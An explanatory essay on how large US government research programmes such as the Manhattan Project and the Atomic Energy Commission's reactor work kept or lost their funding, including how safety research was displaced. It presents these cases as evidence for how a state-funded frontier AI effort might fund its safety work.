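# Large government research programmes, self-sustaining budgets and the case of a state-funded frontier AI effort

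## What it means for a research budget to sustain itself

Governments sometimes fund research programmes with one very difficult goal, such as an atomic bomb, a Moon landing or a shield against nuclear missiles. Some of these programmes closed when they reached the goal or when legislators lost patience. Others kept their laboratories, contractors and staff for decades after the original reason for them had gone. A programme has a *self-sustaining budget* when its funding continues mainly because the programme has created groups with an interest in keeping it, rather than because of progress towards its goal. These groups are its employees, the companies that hold its contracts, the officials who manage those contracts, and the legislators whose districts receive the money.

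In November 2025 the US government began the Genesis Mission, which applies artificial intelligence to scientific research through the Department of Energy's laboratories. Some writers have proposed going further, with a state-funded frontier AI effort in which a government pays for, and at least partly directs, the building of the most capable general-purpose models. If such an effort acquired defenders who needed it to continue, its safety work (research, testing and oversight meant to prevent harm from what the programme builds) might receive steady funding or might lose out to construction and contracts. Past programmes are the main evidence on which outcome is more likely. Most of the well-documented ones are American, and their history is hard to follow without knowing how the US government spends money.

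### From request to payment

Under the US Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated it by law. *Introduction to the Federal Budget Process* (Saturno, 2023) describes the yearly sequence. Early in the year the president sends Congress a budget request, which is not binding. An authorisation is a law that sets up an agency or programme and defines what it may do, but for ordinary research spending it supplies no money. An appropriation gives the agency legal authority to commit a stated sum to a stated purpose, usually within one fiscal year, which begins on 1 October. The agency then commits the money by signing contracts or hiring staff, a step called obligation. The payment, or outlay, comes when the bills fall due, sometimes years later. A large construction project can therefore keep receiving payments well after Congress has cut its new funding.

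Congress can appropriate a very different amount from what the president requests. For fiscal 2026, it gave NASA about $24 billion, nearly $6 billion more than the president had asked for (Riddle, 2026, *President Trump aimed to cut science funding*, NPR). For fiscal 2027, the president asked for $18.8 billion. Congress did not finish its spending bills in time and passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that carries existing funding forward. The resolution holds NASA at $24.4 billion until 11 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). In mid-November, The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* reported that party leaders were already suggesting another stopgap, to February or March.

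When legislators cannot agree, last year's figure is the default. This favours existing programmes, even if no one has judged whether they work. The House of Representatives also favoured existing work in 1876, when it barred appropriations for anything not already authorised but, as Saturno notes, made an exception for "public works and objects as are already in progress". Some nineteenth-century agencies committed their money so fast that Congress felt obliged to vote them more. Congress first legislated against this practice in 1870.

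However, an appropriation does not guarantee spending. The White House budget office releases appropriated money to agencies and can delay it, so a programme with support in Congress can still run short. Education Week's *Ed. Dept. Meets Research Spending Deadline* (2026) reports that the office held back much of the Education Department's 2025 research money until mid-2026. The department obligated nearly all of it by the September deadline, but only after a federal judge told it to hurry. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the administration had broken the law by withholding $78 million for health research, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported in *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds*.

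Congress can also fund programmes outside the annual bills through reconciliation, a special procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. A reconciliation law of July 2025 gave NASA almost $10 billion on top of its annual appropriations, according to The Vanguard USA's *Aerospace Corp. tallies $42.6B in US civil space spending* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the administration sought $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, including $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, as MeriTalk reported in *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon argued that the method suits large one-time investments, but House appropriators called it "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring needs kept in the annual bills. Reconciliation probably both helps and hinders a programme's survival, because it can spare the programme several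 yearly votes but leaves little in the annual bills for a stopgap to carry forward once the money runs out.

### Contractors and laboratories

In a large programme most obligations are contracts. A prime contractor holds the main one and passes parts of the work to subcontractors. Since nobody can price an invention in advance, the government often agrees to cover whatever the work costs and to add a fee. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.306 Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts* (2026), the two sides agree on the fee at the start and it does not vary with actual cost. Suppose they expect a project to cost $100 million and set a fee of $7 million. If the cost rises to $150 million and the government chooses to finish the work, it pays $157 million. The company earns no extra fee, but it loses no money on the overrun, which keeps its engineers employed. According to the regulation, such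 a contract gives "only a minimum incentive to control costs" and should not be used for major systems once early work has shown that the system can probably be built.

Under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, the contractor earns no extra profit by overspending, so the usual complaint that cost-plus contracts reward overspending is not quite right here. The contractor earns more by getting more work. When a contract buys a set level of effort for a set period, each renewal counts as a new purchase with a new fee, so the contractor profits if the programme continues.

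The government also owns laboratories that contractors run, formally called federally funded research and development centres. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces them to the Second World War, when officials wanted scientists whom federal pay and hiring rules would have kept away. There are now 41 centres, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which were both founded to develop the atomic bomb. The centres' contracts run for up to five years and are renewable; Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Federal law exempts the centres from ordinary competitive bidding, on the reasoning that long relationships preserve expertise and independence. Their share of federally financed research and development rose from 5% in 1953 to 17% in 2024.

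Capture alone does not explain that growth. Every year since 1993, Congress has forbidden the Pentagon to set up new centres, and it caps the staff time that existing ones may spend on Pentagon work. Pentagon officials told the GAO that demand for the centres' services is well above the cap.

### Telling self-interest from usefulness

Systems with no purpose except to keep themselves going are popularly called "self-licking ice cream cones". Pete Worden, then a technology official in the US missile defence programme, used the phrase in a 1992 talk. A forum post titled *On Self-Licking Ice Cream Cones* recounts that his main examples were NASA's space shuttle and space station. The phrase is memorable, but using it does not show that a programme has no other purpose, which is hard to establish.

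Two other kinds of programme look like self-sustaining ones from outside. The first continues because it is useful, as when a wartime laboratory turns out to be good at something the country still wants. A rough test of this is whether legislators would start the programme today, at its present cost, if nobody yet worked there. The second continues because the threat behind it remains, as when a weapons programme has met its first goal but an adversary is still building weapons. Most real programmes are mixtures, which is why the definition says "mainly".

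Four observable signs help, though none settles a case alone.

The clearest sign that a research budget sustains itself is funding that does not fall after the programme's goal has been met or abandoned. If funding depended on progress, it should fall at that point. This is weaker evidence when the programme leaves behind something that needs upkeep, such as a weapons stockpile or a contaminated site.

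Goals that widen or change are a related sign. Critics of the contractor-run laboratories call this "mission creep". In 1995 an Energy Department task force warned the department's laboratories against expanding into fields where universities and companies were already doing the work well. The department now requires an in-depth review before its science laboratories take on outside work above a set limit. But a good laboratory ought to find new problems when it has solved the old ones, so a new goal is a sign of a self-sustaining budget only if it came from staff looking for something to do rather than from someone who needed the work done.

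Politicians often cite jobs and industrial capacity in defence of good programmes and bad ones alike, so these arguments are weak evidence. Eos' *Science Escapes Largest Cuts in Latest Budget Bills* (2026) quotes Senator Patty Murray, who defended the 2026 science bills by saying that the president's cuts would mean "killing thousands of good jobs in the process". In the same sentence, she warned of competitors overtaking the United States. The jobs argument becomes informative when a programme's defenders have no other argument left.

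Survival after bad technical reviews is better evidence that a budget sustains itself, provided the reviews really are technical. Los Alamos closed for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million, after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. The GAO has listed the Energy Department's contract management as a high risk since the early 1990s. These are failures of management and safety, and they don't show whether the science was worth funding. Often nobody has collected the evidence needed to judge that. According to Gallo, the GAO found in 2022 that the office overseeing the Pentagon's centres had no yearly access to information on their performance.

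### Three yardsticks of size

Constant dollars remove the effect of inflation, which can turn an apparent rise into a fall. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026), the contractor-run centres spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, up 0.3% on the year before but down 2.4% in constant dollars. A programme's share of federal outlays measures how much of the government's spending it takes, while its share of gross domestic product (GDP) measures its weight in the whole economy.

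*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) applied all three yardsticks to the wartime bomb project, the Moon landings and the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s.

| Programme | Total (billions of 2008 dollars) | Average per year (billions) | Peak share of federal outlays | Peak share of GDP |
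|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb project, 1942–1946 | 22 | 4 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | 98 | 7 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, peak years 1975–1980 | 40 | 7 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Energy research, 1974–2008 | 118 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost the most in total but took the smallest share of GDP. Apollo took more than twice the Manhattan Project's share of federal outlays but an equal share of GDP, because total federal spending was a larger share of GDP during the war.

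Published figures for the same programme differ too, mostly because they cover different things. Apollo peaked at 2.2% of federal outlays and NASA as a whole at about 4.4%, but writers often quote the larger number as if it were Apollo's. Some sources put Apollo's total cost at $19.4 billion and others at $25.4 billion, in the dollars of the time. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's yearly budget submissions to calculate a cost of $20.6 billion for spacecraft, rockets and operations, or $25.8 billion with launch sites, space centres and salaries included. He also warns against the table that the Congressional Research Service relied on, because it mixes proposed spending with contracted spending, misses nearly $1 billion of direct costs and leaves out indirect costs. The 2.2% figure is therefore probably too low.

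The choice of price index matters as well. Dreier uses one made for aerospace projects instead of the consumer index, and gets $309 billion in 2025 dollars. A change in bookkeeping can also look like growth. Idaho National Laboratory reclassified most of its work as research in 2024, which contributed to a $964 million rise in its reported research spending.

### A rapid fall, and what remained

The Congressional Research Service found that funding for the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. This appears to count against the idea of a self-sustaining budget. Funding fell both for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which each had a single clear goal and a government customer, and for energy research, which had several conflicting goals and depended on private buyers. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created in 1980 to back large fuel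 plants, was gone by 1986.

Yet many of the institutions still exist. The bomb project's sites passed to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, then to a successor agency, and in 1977 to the new Department of Energy. Los Alamos spent $4.1 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025. Adjusted for inflation, that is more than half the bomb project's average annual cost. Funding for energy research fell steeply in the 1980s but never to zero, and about two thirds of the $118 billion came outside the six peak years.

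Part of the contradiction comes from where the counting stops. The Congressional Research Service ends its count of spending on the bomb project in 1946 and on Apollo in 1973, so its totals leave out everything the same laboratories and space centres received afterwards. A programme can end on schedule while the organisations it built find other work. The spending curve would look much the same whether Los Alamos lasted because its weapons were useful, because the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own by 1949, or because too many people had come to depend on the laboratory.

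## The atomic bomb project and what followed it, 1939 to the 1950s

In 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge government research on uranium, because they feared Germany might build an atomic bomb. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* dates the first transfer of money to February 1940, when the Army and Navy supplied $6,000 for materials. That June Roosevelt approved a National Defense Research Committee, through which civilian scientists would develop weapons outside the military's laboratories. Its founder, the engineer Vannevar Bush, had it placed in the Executive Office of the President. Blank's *Before there was Oppenheimer there was Vannevar Bush* (2023) explains that the committee could draw funds there without a new law.

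Uranium research moved in 1941 to the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which Bush also ran and which paid for much of the country's other wartime research. In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers began to take over. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says the Corps was chosen because a military service could keep the work secret and because the Corps knew how to build factories. The Corps named its new organisation the Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name.

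### What Congress knew

Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" to defend the project before an appropriations committee. The early money therefore came from funds that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the remark in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. By the end of 1942, the project had also received $85 million from construction money under the Chief of Engineers. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) recommended that the president ask Congress for another $315 million early in 1943. In the meantime, Bush wanted the Chief of Engineers to sign contracts that exceeded his available funds and make up the difference later. This reversed the normal order, in which Congress appropriates money before an agency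 commits it.

The project relied on the Engineers' ordinary funds until its leaders worked out that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal 1945 and had to tell someone in Congress. On 18 February 1944, Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, met the Speaker of the House and the two House party leaders. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Stimson gave the cost so far and the likely total, Bush described how destructive the bomb would be, and Marshall explained how it might help win the war. The legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators heard a similar briefing in June and made a similar promise.

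Congressional leaders probably knew what the money was for when they approved it, though other accounts say they did not. The Congressional Research Service, relying partly on the memoir of the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, describes them as "completely in the dark". But the counterintelligence history names the people who attended and draws on what Bush and Stimson recorded at the time. One of the senators, Elmer Thomas, also wrote in a memoir that he was astonished to learn about the bomb, according to the reporter Catie Edmondson in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Edmondson puts the 1944 appropriation at $800 million, under the heading "expediting production", and found no real floor debate about it. Her work needs some caution. *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2024) reports that the historian Barton Bernstein found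 errors in her newspaper article on the subject and judged that historians already knew most of what it reported.

Nearly everyone else in Congress did not know what the project was. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how the War Department handled those who asked. Robert Patterson, the department's second-ranking civilian, told a House subcommittee in February 1945 that the project had cost $1.2 billion and needed more. He declined to answer several questions, and the subcommittee did not object. The department had already refused a visit by the Senate committee on war spending led by Harry Truman, who became president that April. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who had heard rumours of waste, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He then recommended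 showing Engel a rough breakdown of costs such as land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being".

Engel did visit Oak Ridge, the project's largest site, in May 1945, with four other members of the House Appropriations Committee. Groves guided them for two days, and they came back ready to support the next funding request.

The atomic bomb project did not have a self-sustaining budget during the war, because its money depended on the war itself and on a few leaders' trust in Stimson and Marshall. Local interests could do little to support it, since most legislators did not know what it was. Patterson saw its 120,000 jobs mainly as a threat to secrecy, because workers talked and members of Congress heard from their constituents.

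### From $148 million to $2 billion

The Congressional Research Service gives the project's original cost estimate as $148 million, for work from 1942 to 1944. In December 1942 Bush estimated the total at about $400 million, but warned that unknown factors made even an approximate figure impossible. The project had cost $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946.

Some of the bomb project's early growth had scientific causes. In the second half of 1942, scientists raised their estimate of the explosive material needed for a useful bomb from 5–10 kilograms to 15–25 kilograms, so the factories had to produce more of it. They had also hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two, but three remained. Two separated the explosive form of uranium from the ordinary form, one by forcing a gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion) and the other with magnets.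 The third used nuclear reactors, then called piles, to make plutonium.

Bush's report allowed $150 million to build a diffusion plant and $100 million to build the reactors and their equipment. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives plant costs of $458 million for diffusion and $340 million for Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state. Both were ordinary overruns, though the later figures may cover more than the estimates did. For the magnetic plant, Bush allowed only $10 million because his engineering reviewers wanted no more than a pilot plant; with the equipment of the time, a full-sized one would have needed at least 22,000 separating units. The project built on a large scale anyway, at a plant cost of $301 million. A substantial part of the fivefold growth over Bush's estimate therefore came from decisions to build more.

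Secrecy hid all this from most members of Congress. The spending was part of larger military accounts, so they could not compare one year's request with the last or with any estimate. They also could not ask whether the country needed three production methods. The few leaders who attended the 1944 briefings heard a projected total, but they had promised to prevent discussion.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks the spending down by site.

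| Site or purpose | Cost to end of 1945 (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium and other special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |

More than 80% of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. Wellerstein also separates operating costs from plant costs, which he takes to be mostly construction and other one-off purchases. Plant costs made up 73% of the total. The United States exploded three atomic devices in 1945, but most of the money had gone into the capacity to keep making them, which still existed when the war ended.

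### Priority ratings and what the project absorbed

In the war economy, the bomb project needed priority ratings as well as money to get goods such as pumps and copper. The War Production Board, the civilian agency that directed industry, used these ratings to control scarce goods. A supplier with two orders had to fill the higher-rated one first, even if the other customer offered to pay more. Ratings were thus a means of absorption, by which a programme takes up skilled people, materials or power that others could have used. Bush wrote that without the highest ratings, delays might make it inadvisable to continue the project for wartime use.

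The project's own history, Manhattan District's *Priorities Program*, lists a special AAA rating, a Board directive on power for Hanford, and production schedules for individual equipment makers. It also lists steps to limit interference with other war production, including buying used machine tools and substituting silver for copper. The Treasury lent the silver from the thousands of tons it had in storage. The magnets at Oak Ridge needed heavy electrical conductors, and copper for them would have come out of supplies for ammunition and other equipment. Using silver from the vaults took very little away from other users, so absorbing resources on a large scale doesn't always displace much other work.

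Relative to the whole economy, the project was smaller than its reputation suggests. At its peak, it employed nearly one in every thousand Americans. Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the country's electricity, according to Wellerstein, who cites Cameron Reed's work on the electricity records, rather than the seventh that is popularly claimed. The effects were much heavier locally. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the government took land for the three main sites by compulsory purchase, and some residents had only 30 days to leave.

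Scientists were probably the hardest input to replace, and secrecy may have wasted some of their time. Groves allowed each person to know only what his own job required. Szilard told Congress after the war that this rule had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, while Groves said it improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". Neither could test his claim, because nobody ran a second project with looser rules.

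### A purpose that changed

The project began as a precaution against a German bomb. Germany never mounted a full production programme, but American officials did not know this for most of the war. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) dates the end of their fears to the ALSOS mission of 1944, which sent investigators into Europe behind the advancing armies to look for German atomic work. The project did not slow down, and by April 1945 the likely target was Japan. On 23 April, two weeks before Germany surrendered, the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) presented the bomb as a likely "decisive factor in winning the present war more quickly".

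Wellerstein calls this mission creep. He argues that the bomb was originally meant as a deterrent, but that people came to assume, mostly without question, that the United States would use it. Scientists in Chicago tried and failed to start a discussion of the change near the end of the war. Wellerstein is right about the lack of debate, but the original purpose was less purely defensive than he suggests. In December 1942, when Germany was still the main concern, Bush was already writing that one powerful bomb, with others to follow, might end the war if the enemy were wavering.

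The same report contains an early argument for continuing the work after the war. Bush noted that a reactor making plutonium would also produce heat, and so possibly electricity. He wrote that even if the war looked likely to end before a bomb was ready, there would still be a question of whether to continue this line of work, because the United States had to be among the countries that used atomic power. The project's leaders had found a second reason for it before they had built either of the main plants. A widening goal is one possible sign of a self-sustaining budget, but it is weak evidence here because the scientists had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction two weeks earlier, and atomic power was a real prospect.

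### Two endings

The OSRD and the bomb project both lost their original purpose in August 1945, and their fates were very different.

Bush had always regarded the OSRD as a temporary wartime body and began planning to close it before the war was over. It shut at the end of 1947, despite a distinguished record and a very well-connected director. Closure was easier because the OSRD had worked mainly through contracts with universities and companies, so most of its scientists had positions to return to and it owned no great factories. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, its centre for radar research, had closed by the start of 1946. Some of the work found new sponsors. The Public Health Service took over medical research contracts, and the Navy took over the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which still exists. Bush did campaign for a permanent civilian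 research agency, but he wanted a new one with a different purpose.

When the war ended, the bomb project had reactors, enrichment plants and whole towns that someone had to run or shut down. Restricted Data (2013), Wellerstein's blog on nuclear secrecy, shows that more than 10,000 people left at that point, many of them plant operators at Oak Ridge, and that employment then declined until late 1946. Nobody had yet settled who would control atomic energy. On 1 January 1947 the facilities passed to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that later also ran the country's reactor research, but Wellerstein describes the weapons programme as languishing until the late 1940s.

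The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Korean War began in June 1950. The Commission's spending on military and civilian work together rose from roughly $0.5 billion in fiscal 1950 to $0.9 billion in 1951, $1.7 billion in 1952 and $1.8 billion in 1953. The Commission added a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and large new production sites in South Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio to the facilities it had inherited from the wartime project.

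The timing suggests that outside threat, more than institutional interest, caused the budget to grow. The plants, the contractors and the laboratory at Los Alamos all existed in 1946, when the enterprise was shrinking. If their interests had been enough to raise the budget, it should have risen then. The main changes between 1946 and 1951 were in the outside world. The Commission's scientific advisers also opposed a major expansion of its work. In October 1949 its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, recommended against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, advice that an institution seeking a larger budget would have been unlikely to give. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950.

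Still, institutional interest played a part. Some of the strongest advocates of the hydrogen bomb and the second laboratory were physicists who expected to work on them, notably Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, and they had allies on the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission. The new plants also gave more states a stake in production. After the Korean armistice of 1953, the Commission's spending stayed above $1.5 billion a year for the rest of the decade. This could reflect a self-sustaining budget or a continuing arms race, as the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device within weeks of the armistice.

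Better evidence for institutional interest comes from much later. Representative John Garamendi (2026), a Democrat who has long sought to limit nuclear spending, argues in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb* that Congress now defers to the nuclear establishment and that its internal structure produces a "ratcheting" effect, so that weapons programmes grow but do not shrink. He points out that Congress has repeatedly required the president to keep at least 400 intercontinental missiles, and that it held no hearings on a replacement missile that was severely delayed and over budget. He is a participant in the dispute, and some of his colleagues would answer that Russia and China justify the spending. His examples, though recent, suggest that established interests do more to prevent reductions than to start expansions, which would also fit the events of 1945 to 1953.

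### Safety work, and the bill for waste

The project's best-known safety work was a calculation of whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In the summer of 1942, Teller asked whether the explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing heat that could set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. The reaction could spread only if fusing nuclei released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, chiefly as radiation. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, soon concluded that ignition was practically impossible. In a Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that energy losses exceeded gains at any temperature. They also recommended further work because the experimental basis was thin. The calculations took a few physicists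 a modest amount of time and gave the answer the project needed, so they are weak evidence of how the project would have handled a serious conflict between safety and the schedule.

The reactors posed a more practical problem. Bush reported a very slight chance that making plutonium would destroy all life within a large area of unknown size, but he gave no calculation. In response, the project moved the main plutonium plant from Tennessee to an isolated site where, in Bush's words, "hazards will be confined to plant personnel". Bush also recommended that the government cover any loss or injury claim arising from the contractors' work, including claims brought many years later. This guarantee may have been necessary to attract competent companies, but it also took away a financial reason for them to be careful.

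The project's Chicago laboratory set up a health division in 1942 under the radiologist Robert Stone. The division set exposure limits, monitored workers and studied the effects of radiation on animals. Its work was serious by the standards of the time, but it belonged to the organisation whose hazards it studied and had no independent route to Congress or the public. This lack of independence mattered after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *A New Chilling Secret About the Manhattan Project* (Kaplan, 2023) reports on declassified documents showing that Groves misled both Congress and the public about the effects of radiation, at first from ignorance and later deliberately, even though the project had capable health specialists on its staff.

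The project postponed safety most clearly in its handling of waste. To extract plutonium, workers at Hanford dissolved irradiated uranium in acid, which left large volumes of radioactive liquid. They stored the most dangerous part in underground steel-lined tanks as a temporary measure and discharged much of the rest into the ground. Permanent disposal could wait until after the war because it did not affect when a bomb would be ready. Cold War production then added far more waste, some tanks leaked, and the Energy Department is still emptying the tanks.

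For fiscal 2027 the president requested $8.18 billion for the department's Environmental Management programme, which cleans up such sites, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Allowing for inflation, about four years at that rate would cost as much as the entire wartime project. The president requested $7.14 billion for the department's Office of Science, but the administration also proposed moving $1.2 billion from that office to a new one for AI and quantum research. With that money included, the science request is slightly larger than the cleanup request. Congress had appropriated $8.25 billion for the Office of Science in 2026, and the House bill for 2027 would raise this to $8.53 billion.

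Most of the cleanup bill comes from weapons production. Congress funds the work through separate accounts, and in recent years the account for defence sites has received more than four fifths of the total. Most of the rest goes to old uranium enrichment plants, which first served the weapons programme and later made fuel for power stations. The wartime project created only part of the waste, and much of it came from the Commission's expansion in the 1950s. But the wartime managers established the practice of storing waste and dealing with it later, and their successors continued it for decades after the war no longer justified it.

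## Nuclear power under one agency, 1954 to 1983

The Atomic Energy Commission had taken over the bomb project's plants and laboratories in 1947. In 1954 Congress passed a law that ended the government's monopoly on nuclear technology and told the Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from their hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that promotion, regulation and weapons work proved incompatible within a single agency. Both were staff historians at the agency that later took over regulation, but they also explain the Commission's reasoning. In the 1950s the commissioners thought that an accident could destroy the new industry, but that heavy regulation could stop it from ever starting.

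The two duties came into conflict almost at once. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an advanced reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Commission's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that there was not yet enough information to say the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Meanwhile, the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, had told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. In August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the safety questions before starting the reactor. They refused to show the committee's report to the governor of Michigan. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though without a dangerous release of radioactivity.

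The dispute led Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission, to consider separate agencies for promotion and regulation. Its staff advised against this, mainly because too few qualified people would want a purely regulatory job. Congress instead required the Commission to publish the safeguards committee's reports on licence applications and to hold public hearings.

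### The breeder

The Lake Erie reactor was a breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses. Ordinary reactors depend on uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction but makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. In a breeder, a blanket of uranium-238 surrounds the core. Each atom that splits in the core releases two or three neutrons, and one of these has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. Some of the others reach the blanket, where uranium-238 absorbs them and then decays into plutonium-239, which can also serve as fuel. If more than one new fuel atom forms for each one consumed, the stock of fuel grows.

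If breeders worked at a reasonable cost, the country could use almost all of its uranium instead of less than a hundredth of it. The Commission expected demand for electricity to keep rising fast and supplies of uranium-235 to run short, and it told President Kennedy in 1962 that breeders would be crucial. By 1970 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was calling the breeder "a priority national goal". Walker (1992) writes in *Containing the Atom* that President Nixon endorsed it in June 1971 partly on its merits and partly to please Chet Holifield, a senior member of the Joint Committee. Holifield also chaired the House committee that would handle Nixon's plan to reorganise the government.

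### Paying for safety tests

Utilities were buying light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the core. Manufacturers sold 4 in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new designs were for 800 megawatts or more, although the industry had run nothing larger than about 200 megawatts.

The Commission's experts worried most about an accident in which a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water. The chain reaction would stop, but the radioactive products of earlier fission would keep producing heat. Unless an emergency system flooded the core again within a minute or so, the fuel could melt and burn through the steel vessel around it. Engineers had counted on the containment building to hold whatever got out, but in 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that in a large reactor the containment might fail too. Public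 safety therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling, which nobody had tested under realistic accident conditions.

The Commission was preparing the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a $19.4 million plan to drain the coolant from a small working reactor. Idaho National Laboratory dates the start of the project to 1963. In 1967 the Commission redirected it towards emergency cooling, and its contractor, the Phillips Petroleum Company, expected to run the first tests with a nuclear core in 1971. By early 1970 the estimate had slipped to late 1974.

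Funding for light-water safety research also fell in these years. Walker puts it at more than $30 million a year in the mid-1960s and about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971. Funding for breeder safety research rose from $5.2 million in fiscal 1969 to $7 million in fiscal 1970. The White House budget office had refused the large increases the Commission requested, so more money for one reactor meant less for the other. Milton Shaw, who ran the Commission's reactor development division, decided how to divide the funds. Walker thinks protests from the regulatory staff would have been futile, because only the commissioners could have overruled Shaw and they supported him. The Joint Committee was also pressing for faster progress on the breeder.

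By these figures, the breeder displaced light-water safety research mainly because money went to breeder safety research instead. Critics at the time made a more serious charge. Robert Gillette, a reporter for *Science*, wrote in 1972 that Shaw's office had spent money meant for the safety of ordinary reactors on developing the breeder itself. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter first published in 1974 and sympathetic to the critics, cites Gillette's figure that the Commission diverted or left unspent $12 million from 1965 to 1968, or 8.5% of what Congress had appropriated for reactor safety research. That implies a total of about $140 million over the four years, which fits Walker's numbers. The two accounts mostly cover different years, so both may be right.

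The change of purpose in 1967 held up construction of the Loss-of-Fluid Test for about two years, and Shaw complained repeatedly that Phillips managed the project badly. Shaw added to the delay by insisting that the test reactor meet strict quality standards, which Phillips said made little sense for a reactor built to have an accident. The test's own funding rose gradually, and a shortage of money does not explain most of the delay.

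The cuts fell harder on smaller experiments. By early 1971, eight of the twelve researchers in Idaho who supported the main test were due to lose their jobs. The safeguards committee had been asking since 1966 for research on how a reactor might survive a meltdown, but Shaw's division never began a major study. In June 1971 the Commission stopped paying for experiments at Oak Ridge in which fuel rods had swollen and ruptured at lower temperatures than expected. William Cottrell, the laboratory's director of nuclear safety research, wrote that he was "astounded" at the decision.

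Shaw's budget also shaped reactor research outside safety. Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, identifies him as the key figure in a reorganisation that ended work on alternative designs. Rofer was a young employee of the reactor division at Los Alamos when it was suddenly dissolved.

### A test that failed, and the 1972 hearings

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model reactor with a nine-inch core. Steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The computer programs that the Commission relied on to judge emergency cooling systems had not predicted this. The result did not show that real systems would fail, because a full-sized reactor had a twelve-foot core and several cooling loops, while the model had only one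 loop.

The Commission tried to keep the news inside the agency, and for a time did not tell even the Joint Committee. When the news leaked, Seaborg asked the budget office for emergency research money and got $2 million, though one of his senior officials thought $30–40 million was needed. In June 1971, before its own task force had finished, the Commission issued interim rules that limited the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,300°F (1,260°C) in an accident. Licensing boards and outside scientists were not satisfied, and the Commission agreed to hold national hearings. The hearings opened in January 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half.

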